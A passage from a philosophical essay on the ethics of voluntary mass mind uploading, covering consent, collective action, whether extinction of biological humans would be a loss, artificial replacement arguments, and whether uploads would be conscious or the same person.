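The principle he offers in response to the philosopher David Boonin is also weaker than it might look. On this principle, an act is wrong if its outcome is much worse than that of an available alternative that leaves nobody worse off, respects everyone's rights and has no other moral fault. The principle would not require people to give up uploading, because that would leave those who wanted to upload worse off. It might require something like storing eggs and sperm, if that were practically no burden on anyone and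 if the end of biological humanity were much worse than its continuation.

Vinding (2022), writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, tries to isolate what is supposed to be bad about a chosen extinction. He describes a world whose inhabitants all strongly prefer not to have children. Robots without feelings care for them in old age. The inhabitants know their choice will end in extinction, are at peace with this, and think it morally the best or least bad outcome. Nobody suffers violence or has their wishes overridden. If extinction is still bad here, he argues, it must be because happy people who could have existed will not.

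Vinding then adds a button that would force the inhabitants to procreate, so that a vast number of happy people would eventually live. In a harsher version, pressing it would also make everyone now alive suffer intensely for a significant part of their lives. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, face an awkward choice if they think it very important to create happy lives. They can press the button, which seems monstrous, or leave it alone. If they leave it alone, he argues, creating happy people cannot matter so much, since countless generations of them would not justify overriding the wishes of one generation.

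The argument works best against the people it targets, who think that only outcomes determine what we should do. Others can refuse to press the button and still hold that future lives have value. It would be wrong to kill a healthy man and give his organs to five dying patients, but this doesn't show that five lives matter no more than one. It may only show that some ways of treating people are wrong, even for very good ends. So the thought experiment gives strong evidence that it would be wrong to *force* people to keep a species going, but much weaker evidence that nothing would be lost if they let it end.

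A similar button in the uploading scenario might disable every scanner. Pressing it would be at least as hard to justify because, if uploading works, everyone who was about to escape a fatal illness by uploading would die.

### Where the comparison with childlessness breaks down

Voluntary mass uploading would end the species only if people also had too few children, so childlessness is part of the scenario as well as an analogy for it. Anyone who thinks they owe it to someone to have children therefore has an objection to mass uploading that doesn't depend on their view of uploading itself.

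The main difference is that nobody is left when the last childless person dies, whereas billions of uploads remain after a mass upload. This should make the process less distressing. Many people would despair if they thought that soon no one would carry on their work, but an uploaded cancer researcher could still have colleagues, and an uploaded violinist could still have an audience. Anna could grieve that no more human babies would be born, but she wouldn't also have to grieve for the end of music.

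It also means somebody will be around to regret the decision. In Vinding's world, any regrets end with the last death. Uploads might live for a very long time, and a choice that seemed right at seventy could look like a mistake after three centuries. Regret does not invalidate consent, any more than a divorce shows that someone married under duress. But if the uploads found that the company had concealed something important from them, billions of people would have a genuine complaint.

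Consent also has a different role in the two cases. A couple who decide against children need nobody's permission, though nobody should force the decision on them. Uploading involves one person doing something drastic to another, so it requires valid consent from every person uploaded.

### People who cannot be asked

Universal consent normally means the consent of everyone alive, but merely possible people might have claims too. Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick both assume that nonexistence cannot harm such people and so gives them no claim to be brought into existence. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply that nothing inherent in Finneron-Burns's and Frick's moral theories rules out these "existential" claims. If possible people do have such claims, the living cannot waive them, even unanimously.

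It is difficult to say how strong the claims of possible people could be. A couple with two happy children could usually have had a third, and most people do not think the couple wronged anybody by stopping. If the claims are weak enough to permit that, a person who uploads childless has not obviously violated them either. The uploads might also create new digital people, so some possible people would get lives, though not the ones who would otherwise have been born.

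The dead might also be wronged. In "Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past", Kaczmarek and Beard argue that many people in the past sacrificed a great deal to benefit later generations, that preventing extinction makes those sacrifices more worthwhile, and that we wrong these people if we squander what they gave us. In "Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness", Finneron-Burns (2021) objects that the idea of realising a sacrifice's benefits is ambiguous, and that Kaczmarek and Beard's argument depends on an unsupported assumption about the benefits of coming into existence.

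Even if Kaczmarek and Beard are right about extinction in general, their argument has less force against uploading. A campaigner who went to prison for the right to vote did it so that later people could live in a democracy. If her great-grandchildren upload and still hold elections, they have hardly wasted her sacrifice. The argument would apply only to people who made sacrifices specifically so that there would always be *biological* humans, and few people in the past could have had the distinction between biological and uploaded humans in mind.

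### Nobody agreed to the end of the species

Even valid consent covers only some of what follows from it. *The Scope of Consent* gives the example of a woman who permits a man to enter her home. She has not thereby permitted him to kiss her, or anyone else to come in. Likewise, someone who signs the form at an uploading clinic agrees to the scan, and perhaps to life as an upload, but not to the end of biological humanity. That would still be true of each person if all eight billion people signed.

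This gap doesn't arise in Vinding's world, because he stipulates that everyone prefers extinction to the alternative. In voluntary mass uploading, people might want to upload while hoping that others won't.

The gap between consenting to one's own upload and consenting to the end of the species matters only if somebody had a claim to waive. When young families leave a village one after another, the school eventually closes. None of the parents consented to that, but we do not usually say they wronged each other by moving, because nobody had a right that the others stay. Similarly, mass uploading wrongs people by ending the species only if they had a claim to its continuing. The holdouts most plausibly had such a claim, and it is much less clear that the uploaders did.

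Even if everyone consents, everyone could end up worse off. Suppose each person values uploading at 10 points and avoiding a world without biological humans at 15. One person's choice makes practically no difference to whether the species survives, so each person gains 10 points by uploading, whatever the others do. But if everyone uploads, everyone ends up 5 points worse off than if nobody had. Each person has acted reasonably and consented to everything done to them, but they all get an outcome that none of them wanted.

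They would not need to give up uploading to avoid this. Suppose that ten thousand biological humans would be enough to keep the species going. With eight billion people, a lottery to choose who stayed would give each a 1 in 800,000 chance of missing the 10 points, in return for avoiding a loss of 15. Everyone would have reason to accept it, and it might be better still to pay volunteers. (Either arrangement would have to be repeated in each generation, and it would involve children who had agreed to nothing.)

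In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses a problem of this kind, in which everyone in a group would be better off if none of them had more than two children than if all of them did. He considers compulsory sterilization after the second child, ideally reversible if a child died. This sounds horrendous, but he suggests that unanimous support in a referendum "might remove what is horrendous in the compulsion". He also considers a gentler solution, in which each person promises to do their part if everyone else makes the same promise, though he admits that unanimity is hard to get in a large group.

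It is less clear whether the uploaders act *wrongly* if there is no agreement among them. Parfit argues that an act which harms no one by itself may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. If two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither man made a difference, but both acted wrongly. However, each gunman attacked someone, while each uploader only made a decision about her own life. It is also hard to say which uploaders ended the species. Parfit defines the group that together does harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Any ten thousand uploaders of childbearing age could have prevented extinction by not uploading, so an enormous number of groups fit this definition, and there is no reason to blame one rather than another.

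Four years later, in the rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit decided that his appeal to sets of acts had been a mistake. He still thought that each of us could act rightly while we together act wrongly, just as each of us can be weak while we are strong together. By "wrongly" he meant that the group could have produced a better outcome. He did not think this implied that anybody deserved blame, because only individuals can deserve it. This seems a better description of a mass upload that everyone regrets, in which the uploaders together did something worse than they could have done but no uploader wronged another.

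The order in which people upload complicates this. Each of the first billion can truthfully say that their own choice makes no difference to whether biological humans survive, but once only ten thousand remain, each departure matters. It would be unfair to tell those ten thousand that they must stay because everyone else has left, even though they are the first whose staying would achieve much.

A collective vote could help with some of these problems. In Parfit's view, a group makes no decision beyond those its members make, so a referendum would not create an agent called humanity that could consent for everyone. But while the clinic asks Anna whether she wants to upload, in a referendum she would say whether she accepts that there will be no more biological humans. If every informed voter said yes, they would all have agreed to the outcome and not just to their own part in it. If many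 said no, they would learn that they had a problem in common, and could organise the lottery or pay the volunteers.

A majority cannot waive someone else's claim. If Anna has a claim that the species continue, 99 per cent of voters cannot give it up for her, and if she has no such claim, no vote is needed to avoid wronging her. A vote that is not unanimous is therefore more useful for finding out what people want and acting on it together than as a form of consent.

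Even a unanimous vote would not be binding forever. If the process took several generations, the original voters could not consent for people born later, who would have to be asked themselves. By then it would be unclear who should vote, since uploads might outnumber biological humans by millions to one. The original voters might also change their minds, as a woman who voted yes at twenty might want a child at thirty. People can normally withdraw consent to a process that can still be stopped, and this one could be stopped until the last birth.

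## Could something be lost even if no one is wronged?

Henry Sidgwick, one of the founders of modern utilitarianism, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" (quoted in Beard and Kaczmarek). Such a refusal might have no victims. Sidgwick objected to it because of what would be missing afterwards, but he did not object to any one person's celibacy, because other people would keep the population up.

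Further-loss views generalise this thought. On these views, even a painless extinction that everyone chose would make the world worse, because it would have no humanity in it or because of what humanity never got to do, whereas on the equivalence view there would be nothing to regret. Philosophers disagree about what the loss is, and whether mass uploading would cause it depends on whether uploads have what matters. Suppose first that uploads are conscious, have reasonably good lives, and take human culture with them.

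### Happy lives that never happen

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors could rebuild and civilisation might last far longer than it has so far. He expected most people to disagree. For a utilitarian, he wrote, the badness of destroying humankind would lie in "the vast reduction of the possible sum of happiness".

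This assumes what Parfit elsewhere called the Simple View, that any life worth living is good in itself and that the goodness of such lives does not diminish as their number grows. On this view, mass uploading need not involve any loss and might be an enormous gain. Uploads don't need farmland, and a trillion of them would live a hundred times as many years of life each year as ten billion biological humans. If most of them were wretched, mass uploading would be a disaster on the Simple View because of their misery, not because *Homo sapiens* had gone.

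Many philosophers reject the Simple View. John Broome uses the term "intuition of neutrality" for the idea that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. Someone who shares this intuition will not count the happy lives that extinction prevents as a loss. They might still want humanity to continue, but they would need another reason.

### Unfinished projects and old attachments

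The philosopher Jonathan Bennett did not believe that possible people's happiness gives us reason to create them, but he still thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it had been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours weren't complete. He regarded this as a personal preference. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to turn it into a reason that other people should recognise.

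Knutzen distinguishes projects that have a goal from those that simply go on. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, so we can get closer to it. Art probably has no such goal, and although it may be good for people to keep painting, nobody could finish painting. If humanity died out next year, both would stop, but science would also be left unfinished, which Knutzen thinks is a distinct kind of loss. This loss doesn't depend on happiness. Knutzen thinks it would be meaningful for our descendants to find a unified theory of the physical forces even if it made no one better off.

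Mass uploading would hardly interrupt projects that span generations. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they don't see. Uploaded physicists would carry on the work, and might get further if they no longer died at eighty. Some projects would end abruptly. Nobody would ever finish developing a fully effective malaria vaccine, because nobody would be left to catch malaria. But people want the vaccine because malaria makes people ill, so the end of that illness would be a success of a sort. Knutzen similarly says that it is urgent to feed people if there are going to be people, but that this isn't a reason for there to be people.

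Samuel Scheffler's account, which Knutzen uses as a contrast, is about preserving things rather than completing them. People are attached to languages, musical traditions, religions and ways of living together, and part of valuing such things is wanting them to last. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler imagines that the human race becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, yet he expects many activities would come to seem pointless to the people doing them. Uploads would remove most of the cause for despair, since someone would still be reading the novels and arguing about the scriptures.

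But Scheffler's view counts against rapid change, even change for the better, and uploads might change very rapidly. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* for Econlib, points out that in Hanson's world uploads live through millennia in a single human year. After a decade their culture might be as far from ours as ours is from the cave painters'. Unlike the cave painters, though, some of the people who remember the old ways might still be running. The loss, if there is one, comes from the speed, and uploads could avoid it by running more slowly or being more conservative.

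Kaczmarek and Beard's argument about debts to the past is slightly out of place here, since they think extinction would wrong the dead who made sacrifices for posterity. But their reply to Finneron-Burns's criticism clarifies what uploads would have to do to honour these debts. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, they argue that a sacrifice can always be more or less worthwhile, depending on what its beneficiaries make of it, and doesn't have to pass some threshold. They rely on the case of Jeff, who needs a liver transplant. A stranger, Michael, gives him part of his own liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years, and Jeff drinks himself to death within four months.

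Uploads would resemble Jeff only if they made less of their inheritance than biological humans would have. If they made more of it, the debt would count in favour of uploading. Kaczmarek and Beard also hold that nobody can owe a greater sacrifice than the benefactor accepted. If, out of gratitude to his ancestors, a man with a fatal illness refused to upload, he would probably be giving up more than most of them did.

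### Humanity for its own sake

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2020) argues that humanity, like a great work of art, has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just for what it produces. The fitting response to something with this kind of value is to try to sustain it. This argument doesn't depend on how many happy lives there will be.

Whether uploads would preserve humanity's value depends on which features of humanity are valuable. Frick gives some indication when he imagines a world of separate generations, which he says has lost valuable things including humanity's sense of history, its cultural traditions and the relationships between parents and children. Uploads would keep the sense of history and the traditions. They would also keep their existing family relationships, but with births stopped, there would soon be no children unless the uploads made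 new minds.

The loss of childhood would be serious, and it is easy to overlook because everyone in the scenario seems to be doing well. Nobody would learn to read or hear an old joke for the first time. The inhabitants might have known each other for four hundred years. Perhaps uploads could emulate an infant's brain and let it grow up among them. If they could, they probably should, but the loss would then be a reason for uploads to raise children and not, or not mainly, a reason for anyone to stay biological.

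Uploads could not replace the living human body. Visitors to Lascaux see a replica of the cave because their breath was damaging the original paintings. If the originals crumbled, most people would think we had lost something, however good the replica was. Perhaps biological humanity is valuable in the same way. The comparison makes the objection look slightly stronger than it is, because if uploading preserves people, the uploads would be us in a different material, not replicas. Still, a way of being alive that includes pregnancy, adolescence, hunger and old age would be gone. Uploads could have virtual bodies that ached after a run, but they wouldn't be organisms.

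If uploads are conscious and carry on human culture, concerns about future happiness, unfinished projects and the sacrifices of the dead give little reason for regret. The remaining reason is attachment to embodied human life, and people disagree greatly about how much it should matter.

### Hanson's 4.9

After reviewing the book, Caplan asked Hanson three questions about his values and published the answers on Econlib (2016). Hanson said that the book presents him as an expert on facts and that his personal values should be irrelevant to it. He then rated the value of the whole future in three scenarios, from 0 (the worst case) to 10 (the best). He gave a 2 if humans continue without any AI until they naturally go extinct, a 5 if we reach the "em stage", with its decent chance of continuing further, and a 4.9 if we reach it and biological humans go extinct a year later.

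Caplan wrote that if robots wiped out mankind, it would be "the worst thing that ever happened", and that even an infinite population of ems would not make it less bad. He was sure Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knew, and could not understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future.

Hanson replied in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" if the total value of the future is huge, which he thinks it is. He has a point. On his scale, reaching the em era is worth three points more than never reaching it, and losing biological humans subtracts a thirtieth of that. If the em era added the equivalent of a trillion good lives, that loss would be as bad as losing 33 billion of them, about four times the world's present population.

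On Hanson's numbers, a policy that gives us a 50 per cent chance of reaching the em era, with biological humans surviving alongside the ems, has an expected value of 3.5. A second policy raises the chance to 52 per cent, but biological humans are sure to die out if it succeeds. Its expected value is about 3.51, so Hanson should choose it and give up the biological species for a chance two percentage points higher. He can say that this is the right choice and that the harm is huge, but I suspect most people would find it as hard to accept as Caplan did.

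Caplan and Hanson were also picturing different events. Caplan described robots killing people, while Hanson gave no cause. An extinction within a year would almost have to involve either mass killing or very fast uploading. If it was killing, the missing tenth of a point has to cover billions of violent deaths as well as the end of the species. Voluntary mass uploading involves no such deaths, so Caplan's horror at a massacre doesn't automatically apply to it. Jared, one of Caplan's readers, proposed a cleaner test. He asked how terrible it would be, on a scale of 1 to 10, to wake up tomorrow and find that everyone in the world was in a computer, mentally exactly as before, and that robot bodies were very cheap.

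Hanson thought that Caplan's reaction made sense only for people who believe that nothing counts morally unless its atoms have the right number of protons. This is unfair to the general worry, because someone can think that uploads matter as much as anybody and still grieve for biological humanity. It is a fairer reply to Caplan's claim about the infinite population. If infinitely many ems led happy lives, it would be strange for their happiness to make no difference at all, so the claim seems to require either that ems feel nothing or that their feelings don't count. In his review, Caplan had complained that Hanson pretends to avoid the philosophy of mind while assuming that ems are as human as we are. Much of their disagreement about value is probably a disagreement about whether ems are conscious.

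### If uploads feel nothing

If uploads are not conscious, mass uploading would involve all the losses discussed above. The upload world would contain no happy lives, which is the loss that matters on the Simple View. Nobody would be left whose attachments could sustain the traditions Scheffler describes, and the sacrifices of past generations would have produced only an elaborate machine.

Knutzen's unfinished projects are probably not an exception, even though unconscious uploads could still publish physics papers. Knutzen describes people passing a chain of lights across the Earth in a pattern that would be beautiful from space, although no observer will ever see it and the participants get nothing from it. Knutzen agrees that this would be pointless, but distinguishes it from science partly because people can take part in science, identify with it and find it meaningful. If no one understood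 the theory of everything, publishing the papers would seem very similar to passing the lights.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, think that unconscious successors would still save part of the value. They consider a humanity that faces extinction anyway, from runaway climate change or an incurable virus, and propose humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular people. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which the mother of a very ill girl hopes that a robot can learn the girl's manner and attitudes well enough to take her place. Unlike an upload, such a robot would learn from stories, recordings and behaviour, not from a copy of the person's brain.

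Lavazza and Vilaça concede that such robots would probably not be conscious, but give two reasons for building them. The robots could behave morally, even sacrificing themselves for each other, which the authors think gives them a value between a tool's and a person's. The robots might also one day restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings that can feel, so that the Earth could recover what it had lost.

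Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts the first of these reasons. He grants that we might survive as unconscious machines if memories and beliefs can exist without experience and if psychological continuity is what makes someone the same person. This survival might even be good for us if knowledge and achievement are good for people whether or not they feel anything. But he thinks few of us would want extra years as something like a sleepwalker, unaware of everything we did, even if we acquired encyclopaedic knowledge or played the piano brilliantly. He also doubts that a world of game-playing systems like DeepMind's AlphaZero, constantly improving with no conscious observer, would have much value.

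Erler's sleepwalker is a good test of whether an unconscious life is good for the person who has it, but it doesn't address the idea of restarting life, which depends on what the robots could bring about later. That idea works badly for uploads, though, for a reason that may also apply to Lavazza and Vilaça's robots. A faithful emulation of a woman who believes she is conscious would say that it is conscious, whether or not it is. Unconscious uploads would therefore report that the transition had gone well, and would see no reason to bring back beings who can feel. Nobody would ever notice the loss, which makes it riskier than most mistakes, because people can usually correct a mistake once someone complains.

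Even people who don't care about bodies have a reason to keep some biological humans while it remains uncertain whether uploads feel anything. If there were a one in ten chance that uploads feel nothing, uploading everyone would carry a one in ten chance of ending all human experience. Ten thousand remaining biological humans would prevent that and could rebuild the population.

Erler concludes that the case for artificial successors is much stronger if they are conscious. If we ourselves carried on in them, he says, the result would be a "benign" extinction, in which humanity disappears but the people who made it up survive. Voluntary mass uploading would, at best, be an extinction of this kind. Replying to Erler, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) maintain that the robots they describe would be worth creating, but deny that our imperfection is a reason to create them to hasten our extinction.

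### Would a better replacement be a reason to go?

Shiller defends that last idea in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), arguing that if we can design artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours, we should bring about our own extinction to make room for them. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls views opposed to further-loss views "pro-extinctionist", a label that fits Shiller's view.

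He begins with a principle most people accept, that it is wrong to benefit ourselves a little if doing so makes life much worse for future generations, even if our choice also changes which people will exist. This is why it is wrong to keep heating the climate for profit, even though the people who suffer might never have been born if we had stopped. He then argues that we should likewise accept a small loss to give future generations much better lives.

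An obvious objection is that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Shiller replies that this distinction doesn't apply when our choices determine who will exist, because those choices don't lower any particular person's well-being. We are choosing between populations, so a rule against choosing the worse-off one is also a rule in favour of choosing the better-off one. He adds that nearly every large policy does some damage in the far future, so we could hardly do anything if harms counted and benefits didn't.

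The rest of the argument depends on two assumptions about technology: that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that we can leave out our defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy. Since land and energy are finite, the resources that now support humans could instead support more of these better lives. Shiller concludes that replacing ourselves is the "good and decent" thing for our species to do, though he does not call it an obligation. He rules out force and suicide, and he would let anyone who wanted children have them. The human population would dwindle while living alongside its artificial successors.

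Shiller's argument is stronger than it first appears because it avoids the hardest problem in population ethics, which is whether creating happy people is better than creating nobody. There will be successors either way, and he asks only which ones they should be. Parfit's Clare faces a similar choice about which child to conceive. Anyone who thinks she should wait two months to have a healthier child has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply beyond our species.

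The best way to resist Shiller's argument is to dispute his claim that we would lose little by being replaced. He thinks our attachment to our own kind resembles bias in favour of one's own sex or race, and some of it surely does. But a Welsh speaker can want there always to be Welsh speakers without thinking them better than anyone else, and the death of the language would be a real loss to her. If billions of people feel that way about humanity, its replacement would not be a trivial loss. Shiller could answer that the benefits recur in every generation for ever, so almost any loss to us is comparatively small. But the argument then relies on one generation giving up what it cares about for the sake of a very large future, and anyone who distrusts such reasoning elsewhere has no special reason to trust it here. Shiller himself allows that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject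 one of its assumptions.

Shiller's argument does not support mass uploading as such. Uploads would start out with our tempers and jealousies, so by his standards they would be poor successors, and the computers that run them could run something better. His argument might even count against uploading. A biological woman makes way for others when she dies at eighty, but as an upload she could go on using electricity for thousands of years. Since Shiller excludes suicide, he could not ask her to switch herself off, so he would have had more reason to persuade her not to upload in the first place.

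Shiller also considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, as pandas and blue whales do. He replies that artificial creatures could be far more diverse than we are, and that if the species has value in itself, a token number of people in small communities would be enough to preserve it. For mass uploading, that concession matters more than the objection, because an upload civilisation could support ten thousand biological humans with almost none of its resources. If Hanson is right that losing the last biological humans would be a huge harm, then even on his values it would be foolish to let that happen, provided enough people were willing to stay and have children.

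### What most people think is bad about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether ordinary people share Parfit's view of the two wars. They questioned 2,507 people in three samples, drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. In the basic version, participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. The researchers counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they judged the difference between the second and third outcomes to be greater than the difference between the first and second.

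Participants agreed that humanity should prevent its extinction, but in the basic version just under a quarter of the British public sample found extinction uniquely bad. Parfit had guessed most people's view correctly, though he would have thought it mistaken. The obvious explanation is that billions of deaths dominate their judgement, and a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people already includes most of those deaths.

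The researchers tested this with another version, in which the catastrophe kills nobody but leaves either 80 per cent or all of the people unable to have children. Just under half of the participants now found extinction uniquely bad, about twice as many as when the catastrophe killed people. This is some evidence that further-loss views are common outside philosophy, and that many people see something especially bad in there being no further generations. Slightly more than half of the participants still did not share that view.

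Sterilisation is the closest of these cases to voluntary mass uploading, but it differs in two ways. The people in the scenario did not choose to be sterile, so some participants may have been reacting to what the catastrophe does to people who wanted children. Sterilised people would also have no successors, whereas uploads would carry on. Most participants did find extinction uniquely bad when told that survival would lead to a utopian future, which suggests that they care about what would come afterwards. People who care about that for its own sake might be content with a future full of happy uploads.

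The researchers also asked about an animal species in place of humans, and again more people judged extinction uniquely bad. These participants seem to have thought it bad for a kind of living creature to disappear, since they can hardly have been thinking of the art or science the species would have produced. *Homo sapiens* would disappear in this sense even if every one of its former members were still talking as an upload.

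## Is uploading death even when it is chosen?

Uploading could be fatal in two ways, even if the upload has the person's voice and memories. The upload might have no experiences, or it might be a conscious person who remembers the original person's life but is someone else. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that neither consciousness nor identity follows from an accurate emulation of someone's brain. Survival requires both, so anyone who doubts either one has a reason to fear uploading.

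### Would the upload feel anything?

On biological theories of consciousness, only living things can have experiences. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci defended a view close to this in a 2014 reply to Chalmers, comparing consciousness to photosynthesis. A computer can model every chemical step by which a leaf makes sugar, but it doesn't make any. If experience depends on the chemistry of neurons in the same way, an emulation could model someone's grief in perfect detail without anyone feeling it.

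John Searle reached a similar conclusion from a thought experiment about language. He imagines sitting in a locked room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in response to the ones people pass in. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle thinks every computer is in this position, whatever program it runs.

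Functionalists reply that experience depends on how the parts of a system affect each other, whatever they are made of. Chalmers, who leans this way, grants that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet but argues that a simulated computer is a computer, so only some properties survive simulation. Pigliucci's comparison works only if consciousness is more like sugar than like calculation, which is what the two sides disagree about.

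Chalmers also gives a positive argument that experience would survive gradual replacement of the brain. Suppose surgeons replace Dave's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Dave will behave as he always has, because each remaining neuron receives the same signals as before. If the finished system feels nothing, Dave's experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded along the way. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron took him from full consciousness to none. If it faded, at some stage he saw the sunset in grey and sincerely called it red, badly wrong about his own experience though his reasoning was intact. Chalmers finds both possibilities harder to believe than that Dave's experience continued.

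It is very hard to accept that consciousness would vanish suddenly, but gradual fading is less absurd than it sounds. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011) compares it to the case of an Alzheimer's patient whose electronic assistant supplies the names she has forgotten, except that Dave wouldn't know he had an assistant. A biological theorist can say that replacing neurons with chips would be like this. Chalmers also has to assume that a chip can copy everything a neuron does that matters to thought, which nobody has shown.

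In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people with relevant expertise how likely it was that brain simulations could, in principle, have experiences (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The median answer was 88 per cent and the mean 81.3 per cent. The sample probably contained too many people who take digital minds seriously, and "in principle" is a lower standard than a particular clinic's procedure would have to meet. Even so, the mean answer left nearly a one in five chance that no brain simulation could have experiences.

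### Would it be the same person?

Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of experience. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. So even if an upload is conscious, a perfect match in organisation is not enough to make it the same person as the original.

Susan Schneider adds in *Artificial You* (2019) that people, like other physical things, move along continuous paths through space. The uploader's brain stays in her skull until the technician destroys it, while information about it goes to a computer elsewhere, or to five computers at once. She can't be five people, so it seems arbitrary to say that she travels with the information when it goes to only one computer.

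If a technician came to shoot BioDave a minute after a non-destructive scan, BioDave would not be reassured to hear that his upload, DigiDave, was running well. Destructive uploading seems to differ only in that the killing happens during the scan.

An optimist can say that Dave continues as whoever is most closely related to him, which is BioDave if he is alive and DigiDave otherwise. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on whether someone else is alive. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply comes from Parfit's discussion of a brain whose two halves go into different bodies. The original person can't be identical to both of the resulting people, but Parfit thinks he has the relation that matters in survival to each of them. On this view, BioDave may regret losing the years he would have had, but uploading has given Dave roughly what people want from survival.

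Gradual uploading provides the best argument for optimism. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that he dies in any particular month, and if losing a few neurons could kill a person, ordinary ageing might have killed most of us already. But if Dave survives a process that takes years, he should also survive one that takes hours or minutes, and destructive uploading looks like the same process done all at once. The pessimist's best answer is that the intermediate stages matter. Most people think a ship is still the same ship after shipwrights replace its planks one by one, but not if they build another from the plans and burn the original.

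Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but says he would hesitate before the destructive kind. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) rejects this preference and questions what could justify it. If there is no relevant difference between the procedures, people who are confident they would survive gradual uploading should be confident they would survive destructive uploading too. But a pessimist who thinks destructive uploading is death can use the same premise to conclude that gradual uploading is a slow way to die.

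Professional philosophers are split on whether people survive teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, cited by Chalmers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival and 31 per cent thought it was death. In a later survey, cited in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), 40.1 per cent said death and 35.2 per cent survival. Uploading should if anything be harder to survive, since it also changes the kind of material a person is made of.

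If the pessimists are right, everyone who uploads dies, and how much each person loses depends on when they do it. A man who uploads at eighty-five with a month to live loses a month, while a woman who uploads at thirty loses perhaps fifty years. Some people would also upload for mistaken reasons. A widower who uploads to join his late wife's upload would be killing himself and leaving a replica of himself with a replica of her.

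### A bet on survival

Agar thinks we can decide whether to upload without settling the metaphysics. He presents uploading as a bet between Searle and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects us to become vastly more intelligent by moving our minds into computers. Whoever is right, someone who refuses to upload stays alive and can still enjoy any improvements that leave her brain intact. Someone who uploads gains a longer and more intelligent life if Kurzweil is right, but if Searle is right, she dies and a machine without a mind takes her place.

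Agar's argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Agar doesn't endorse Pascal's argument, and he recognises that his own differs from it. Pascal's reward is infinite, so its probability hardly matters. Neither of Agar's options offers an infinite reward, so it might be sensible to ignore a tiny chance that Searle is right. Agar argues that the chance isn't tiny, because intelligent people have defended Searle's conclusion with serious arguments, and even someone who thinks they are wrong should leave some room for doubt. He suggests that a person who is 80 per cent sure of Kurzweil's view should still refuse to upload.

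Whether that follows depends on the stakes. Suppose a healthy woman can expect 500 more years with her biological brain, thanks to future medicine, or 10,000 as an upload if she survives uploading. If she cares only about the number of years, she should upload whenever her chance of survival is above 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of 10,000 is 500. At 80 per cent, uploading gives her 8,000 expected years, sixteen times as many as refusing. On these figures, a 20 per cent doubt about survival is far too small to make uploading irrational.

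Agar replies that the extra years and powers are worth much less to her than the figures suggest. He compares two lottery tickets, one with a one in ten chance of $1,000,000 and one with a one in a thousand chance of $100,000,000. Both are worth $100,000 on average, but most of us would prefer the first, because a million already buys most of what we want. Similarly, a woman who is healthy, long-lived and good at languages may have few desires that only an upload could satisfy. Agar even suspects that uploading could be worse for her, since a mind made millions of times more intelligent might stop caring about her children.

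Her break-even point depends on how many biological years the uploaded life is worth to her. The last column gives the figures for someone who will otherwise die in six months.

| Value of the uploaded life, in biological years | Chance of survival needed with 500 years left | Chance needed with six months left |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.05% |
| 625 | 80% | 0.08% |
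| 550 | 91% | 0.09% |

So a person who is 80 per cent sure of surviving should refuse only if the uploaded life is worth less than one and a quarter times the biological one. Ordinary diminishing returns wouldn't make it worth so little. If the value of a life grew only with the square root of its length, 10,000 years would still be worth about four and a half times as much as 500, and the woman should upload if her chance of survival was above 22 per cent. Agar's argument works only if she is nearly indifferent to everything uploading offers, or dislikes it. If she dislikes it, she should refuse even when survival is certain, so the risk of death is irrelevant to the argument.

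His case gets stronger if we include the risk that the upload is conscious but is someone else. He leaves this out by assuming that the upload is either conscious and the same person or not conscious at all. A woman who gave an 88 per cent chance to the upload's being conscious, and a 50 per cent chance to its being her if it was, would put her chance of survival at 44 per cent. She should then refuse unless the uploaded life was worth more than about 2.3 times as much as her biological one. She might also survive but have a bad life. McKenzie and colleagues mention the danger that someone without the upload's interests at heart will control the system it runs on, and note that this is more worrying for people who think the upload would be them.

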